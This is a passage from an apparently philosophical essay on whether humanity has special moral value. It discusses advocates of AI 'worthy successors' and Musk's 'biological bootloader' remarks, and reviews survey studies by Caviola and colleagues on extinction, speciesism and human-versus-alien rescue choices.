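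If Page did say this, Singer's argument does not support him. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) takes the insult to mean that Musk cared more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. Singer would object to anyone who discounted a conscious machine's pain because the machine was not human. But equal consideration also covers the humans whom the AI wiped out, and it gives no weight to a machine that cannot suffer or enjoy anything. Musk could have accepted everything Singer says about species and still thought Page's answer monstrous.

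Some people now openly welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organizes symposia on what he calls a worthy successor. He defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly prefer it to "determine the future path of life itself", according to a 2025 news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes his September 2025 event in New York, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked what we should do if AI could carry it further. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, writes that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted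 in Futurism, says that few people hold such views but that those who do are in positions of great influence.

Faggella's image is a form of personism if the AI is conscious. Not everyone at the New York event seems to have insisted on consciousness. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that he did not mind if humans died out, because AI systems learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. A library also preserves the human spirit in that sense, but nobody thinks a library could take our place.

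*Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes a more careful case that AIs are literally our descendants and that we should indulge them as we indulge our children. It argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is anything that inherits features from an earlier thing, through genes or otherwise. Humans have long evolved mainly through culture, it says, and AIs are inheriting nearly all of our culture that they can. But the post also counts novels and computer viruses as descendants, so descent in this sense cannot be enough to make something a worthy heir. The post adds that the descendants most worth indulging include those that least hurt other descendants, and a machine that killed our children would not meet that standard.

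Critics object on different grounds. At the symposium, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI could remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Torres compares the new visions with twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters favoured certain groups of humans. Samuel replies to Faggella that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is close to Williams's answer, and conscious successors could say the same about themselves. Samuel does not want to preserve humans exactly as they are. She finds answers like Pope Leo's, that we have a duty to remain "profoundly human", insufficient because our species has always been changing.

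Musk may have moved towards the view he attributes to Page. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls that in 2014 he hoped humans were not just a "biological boot loader". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. After Musk gave an interview in early 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about human survival, so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

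The scientist Gary Marcus, whose reaction appears in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that Musk is still concerned about AI safety, and the post does not say that humans should disappear. If Mowshowitz is right, though, Musk now requires our successors to be conscious and intelligent, as a personist would, whereas the answer he attributes to Page required only that artificial intelligence survive.

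## What people judge when species and personhood come apart

Philosophers on every side of this dispute appeal to what most people think. Williams expects us to send help as soon as we hear that human beings are in a burning building, and Kagan doubts that anyone thinks Superman matters less because he isn't human. Psychologists have tested some of these claims, mostly in online surveys.

### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

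Most people say human extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In the United States, 68.6 per cent of 185 respondents in 2022 and 66.1 per cent of 251 in 2024 answered "bad", as did 69.9 per cent of 143 Chinese respondents in 2023. Fewer than one in ten in each survey said it would be good.

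In 2024 the researchers defined extinction to mean that "no human being will ever live anymore". This definition fits a world of flourishing successors as well as an empty one, but most respondents imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Successors who continued our work could preserve much of the progress, and the pain would be the same whatever came afterwards. Nonhuman successors could also be the future generations we have a duty to protect, unless that duty covers only humans.

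Derek Parfit considered how much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between the first two, but he saw it between the last two. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this comparison to the public. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the share killed from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable.

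Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the death of 80 per cent of the population, or the one between that and total extinction. Anyone who judges by the number of deaths should choose the first, because the second involves only the remaining 20 per cent. The researchers counted people who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

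They also wrote four variations. One was about zebras, one made people sterile instead of killing them, and one reminded participants to consider the long term. In the last, humanity would go on to a utopia unless everyone died. The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share of those asked who found extinction uniquely bad.

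| Version | British adults | Americans | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Humans become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Humans die, with long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Humans die, with utopia at stake | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

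In both public samples, people asked about zebras were almost twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad as people asked about humans. Each participant considered only one species, so this doesn't mean they thought zebra extinction was worse than ours. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people focus less on the individual victims when the victims are animals, which may make the end of the species stand out more.

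That could be evidence that some people value a species for its own sake, as Rolston does, because zebras are not persons and have no science that extinction would leave unfinished. But respondents may instead have been thinking of zebras who would never be born, or of people who would never see one. If respondents did value the species for its own sake, they valued a zebra species in the same way as the human species, which gives Homo sapiens no special place.

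The utopia version had the largest effect in the public samples. Participants read about a future without war, crime or sadness, and read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. People evidently care about these things when someone points them out. But every good future in the experiment was a human one, so the answers don't show whether people would have been content for non-humans to enjoy such a future instead.

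### A scale for speciesism

Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed a questionnaire to measure how speciesist a person is. They use "speciesist" descriptively, to mean giving individuals different moral worth because of their species. Across five studies with students and members of the public, people's scores were stable over four weeks, and those who scored higher also tended to be more racist, sexist and homophobic. Scores also predicted how people divided money and time between causes, and what they chose to eat.

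Caviola's *The Psychology of Speciesism* describes the findings most relevant to personhood. People were much more willing to help a severely mentally disabled human than a chimpanzee, even if they believed the chimpanzee was more intelligent and more capable of suffering. They also preferred helping dogs to pigs, although they knew the two were roughly equal in intelligence and capacity to suffer.

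The questionnaire separates species from personhood less well. Its first item, reproduced in Faunalytics' *A New, Validated Measure Of Speciesism*, is "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." A modal personist could agree with this if she thought that no animal could have been a person and that every human could have been. She might also choose the disabled human over the chimpanzee.

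The correlation with racism does not show that speciesism is wrong either, since a view can be correct even if racists are more likely to hold it. Caviola calls the research purely descriptive, though he thinks the link might make people question speciesism.

### Humans and non-humans with equal minds

A better test holds mental capacities fixed and varies the species. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) ran six studies of this kind for *Humans first*. They recruited 2,217 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and analysed the answers of 1,919 after attention and comprehension checks.

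In the first study, 250 participants read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans. Those at a lower level were not self-aware and could not plan. Those at a higher level were somewhat self-aware, had some language and a basic sense of right and wrong, and could make simple plans. The researchers told participants that humans and chimpanzees at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally. In the scenario, two individuals had a fatal disease, and there was medicine for only one. A second study, with 253 participants, added chimpanzees and humans with human-level or greater abilities.

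A later study used two imaginary extraterrestrial species, Atlans and Bredlans, whose minds were as advanced as ours. The 214 participants said whom a human or an Atlan rescuer should help.

| Choice | Human first | Either | Non-human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee, both lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Human and chimpanzee, both higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Lower human, higher chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
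| Second study, equal capacities (average) | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Second study, chimpanzee more capable (average) | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| Human and Atlan, human rescuer | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Human and Atlan, Atlan rescuer | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Human and Bredlan, Atlan rescuer | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |

The third row is the hardest to explain if personism is meant to describe what people think. The human is not a person and the chimpanzee is close to being one, yet two thirds of participants would save the human. Modal personism explains why the human counts for more than an ordinary animal, but not why she should come before one that is already close to being a person. Mental capacity still made a difference, since more than a quarter of participants in the second study chose the chimpanzee when it had the better mind.

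Another study, with 559 participants, tested the species-norm view. Some participants read that a typical Atlan had a mind like a human's, and others that it had a mind like a monkey's, though individual Atlans could differ from the norm. If people judged individuals by what is typical of their species, they should have favoured Atlans more when the typical Atlan had a humanlike mind. On average over four choices, 55.1 per cent put humans before Atlans when the typical Atlan had a humanlike mind, and 60.2 per cent did so when it had a monkeylike mind, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third group chose between humans and monkeys, and 85.3 per cent put the humans first.

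One of the four choices was between a human with basic capacities and an advanced Atlan from the cleverer species. The average answer was 4.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, almost exactly the midpoint. Individual answers varied widely, so people were divided rather than uniformly indifferent. Personhood weighed about as much as species in this choice, which was not the case with chimpanzees.

### Whose preference it is

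The last three rows of the table help to separate the partiality claim from the membership claim. If each species may favour its own, an Atlan should be as free to save an Atlan as a human is to save a human. If humans simply count for more, the Atlan should save the human too. Caviola and colleagues call these positions species-relativism and species-absolutism, and find some support for both. More people endorsed a human's loyalty to humans than an Atlan's loyalty to Atlans. (They write that a coin flip was the commonest answer in every case, but their own figures show a majority for the human when a human rescuer was choosing between a human and an Atlan.)

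An Atlan choosing between a human and a Bredlan is like the alien astronomer, because neither is her own kind. Nearly three quarters of participants thought she should flip a coin, while 18.2 per cent thought she should favour the human and 10 per cent the Bredlan. So some people accept the membership claim, but most of the preference for humans disappears when the person choosing is not human.

The pattern was weaker with less capable beings. In one study, 394 people considered a rescuer who had to decide whether to feed trapped humans or trapped chimpanzees with similar abilities. When participants had to pick one group, 79 per cent said that a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60 per cent said that a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees.

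In the final study, which had 249 participants, 63.3 per cent of those asked about helping would help a human before an Atlan, but only 35.1 per cent of those asked about harming would actively harm an Atlan to help a human. This fits McMahan's view that special relations do more to strengthen our reasons to help than to weaken our reasons not to kill. The comparison is rough, because people who refused to harm the Atlan could do nothing, whereas those asked about helping had to help someone. The figures for monkeys were higher, at 81.8 and 57 per cent, even though participants rated the minds of typical monkeys and Atlans about equally. Some participants may therefore have a particular bias against animals, which might not extend to artificial successors.

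### Whether most people are speciesists

Travis Timmerman argues in *You're Probably Not Really a Speciesist* (2018) that even people who call themselves speciesists do not actually believe in speciesism. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, describes Timmerman's two main examples. Anomaly has human parents, but a mutation makes her unable to ever have children with a human. She looks like any other baby, but her mind will never surpass a dog's. Irene is a human with a similar mind. A cruel scientist gives her a drug that makes her look exactly like a dog but does not change her DNA.

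Anomaly is not human if species depends on genes, and Irene is not human if it depends on visible traits. Timmerman expects self-described speciesists to insist that both matter as much as any human. He concludes that these speciesists would give up the claim that all humans have a higher status than all non-humans, and so never really believed it.

Jaquet answers that someone who gives up a claim on learning what it implies has usually changed his mind. A vegan who thinks it wrong to eat any animal may give up that view on learning that oysters feel nothing, but he did hold it before. Jaquet also denies that speciesists must hold any view about moral status, since many people are racists without ever having thought about it.

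His other reply is that speciesists would call both Anomaly and Irene human, and reject any definition of species that excluded them. That seems likely, but it means that the group they favour is not strictly the biological species, as with Grau's reply about people made of silicon.

Jaquet cites the Atlan experiment, in which over half of participants put humans first, against Kagan's claim that most of us are not speciesists. His figures average choices between equal minds with choices between unequal ones, and he is wrong to say that most people favoured the human regardless of mental abilities. But in the later study, where all the minds were equally advanced, nearly the same majority put humans first. That result is good evidence against Kagan's prediction that people would treat intelligent aliens just like humans.

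As Jaquet notes, Kagan meant to deny both that we favour humans as our own kind and that we think everyone should favour them. The experiments count heavily against the first denial but only slightly against the second, because someone can save a human first without thinking that the Atlan's life matters less, just as a father can save his daughter first.

Jaquet also considers whether people use species as a shortcut for judging personhood, as an airline might use a pilot's age to judge his eyesight. He imagines glasses that make persons glow, and doubts that wearers would start treating humans who don't glow like farm animals. The experiments support him, since people still preferred humans after being told about everyone's mental capacities. But a shortcut can become a habit that persists despite better information, and Jaquet raises the reply that some shortcuts are less flexible than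 others.

### From what people think to what is true

These results are evidence against some philosophers' claims about common sense. Defenders of the species norm, for example, can no longer assume that ordinary people share their reasoning. People's judgments also depend on how the scenario is described. The share of British participants who found human extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 77 per cent when the description included a utopian future, so a philosopher's report that extinction "seems" uniquely bad may partly reflect the future she has in mind.

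Majority opinion cannot make the human species valuable, just as a survey of slave owners could not have shown that white people mattered more. In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola (2022) doubt that such findings can conclusively settle large questions in ethical theory.

Psychological findings might still weaken an intuition by explaining where it comes from. *Humans first* suggests, speculatively, that favouring humans extends the ordinary habit of favouring one's own group. *Becoming speciesist*, by Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, reports that children put humans before animals less than adults do, so growing up in a particular society may strengthen the preference. If we would feel that humans had special value whether or not they did, the feeling is poor evidence that they do. This damages the membership and species-value claims more than it damages partiality,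 which doesn't require humans to be worth more than anyone else.

### How to test the replacement comparison

Participants in these studies were never asked to compare a human future with an equally good future of non-human persons. The rescue cases concern individuals who already exist, and the extinction questions mostly compare human survival with extinction that leaves no successors. Someone who would always save a human before an Atlan might still be quite content for Atlans to live on after humans die out.

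In a direct test, participants would compare two futures of the same length, with the same number of persons living equally good lives. In one, humans have enough children to replace themselves. In the other, humans freely choose to have fewer, and non-human persons gradually take their place. Nobody dies early in either future. Participants could say that one future is better or that the two are equally good.

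The researchers would then randomly vary whether the successors are our altered descendants, unrelated living creatures or conscious machines, and whether they inherit our culture or know nothing of it. For comparison, some participants would read about the descendants of a lost human colony who had forgotten everything about Earth. If people preferred non-human heirs who kept our culture to these humans, they would be putting culture before species.

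Other participants would compare futures in which humans had lost their reason, as in the Stupid Virus case. Varying species and personhood separately would show whether being human adds value by itself or only in beings who can reason. Each participant should also say which future she would choose and which an alien astronomer ought to prefer. Someone who chose the human future for herself but said the astronomer should regard the two as equal would be expressing partiality.

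People may not believe what the researchers tell them about machines, so the survey would have to ask how likely they think it is that the successors are conscious persons. It could then improve the successors' lives step by step until the participant found the two futures equally good. On the earlier formula, with *p* for that likelihood and *q* for how good the successors' future is compared with ours, the share of value that she gives to the species is

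*s* = 1 − 1/(*pq*)

A participant who put *p* at 0.9 and switched when *q* reached 1.5 would have an *s* of about 0.26. This would also include any value she placed on culture or kinship, unless the successors in her version had those too. Some people might never switch, however good the successors' lives became. The researchers would then have to ask whether these people were defending the species or refusing to trade one population for another at all.
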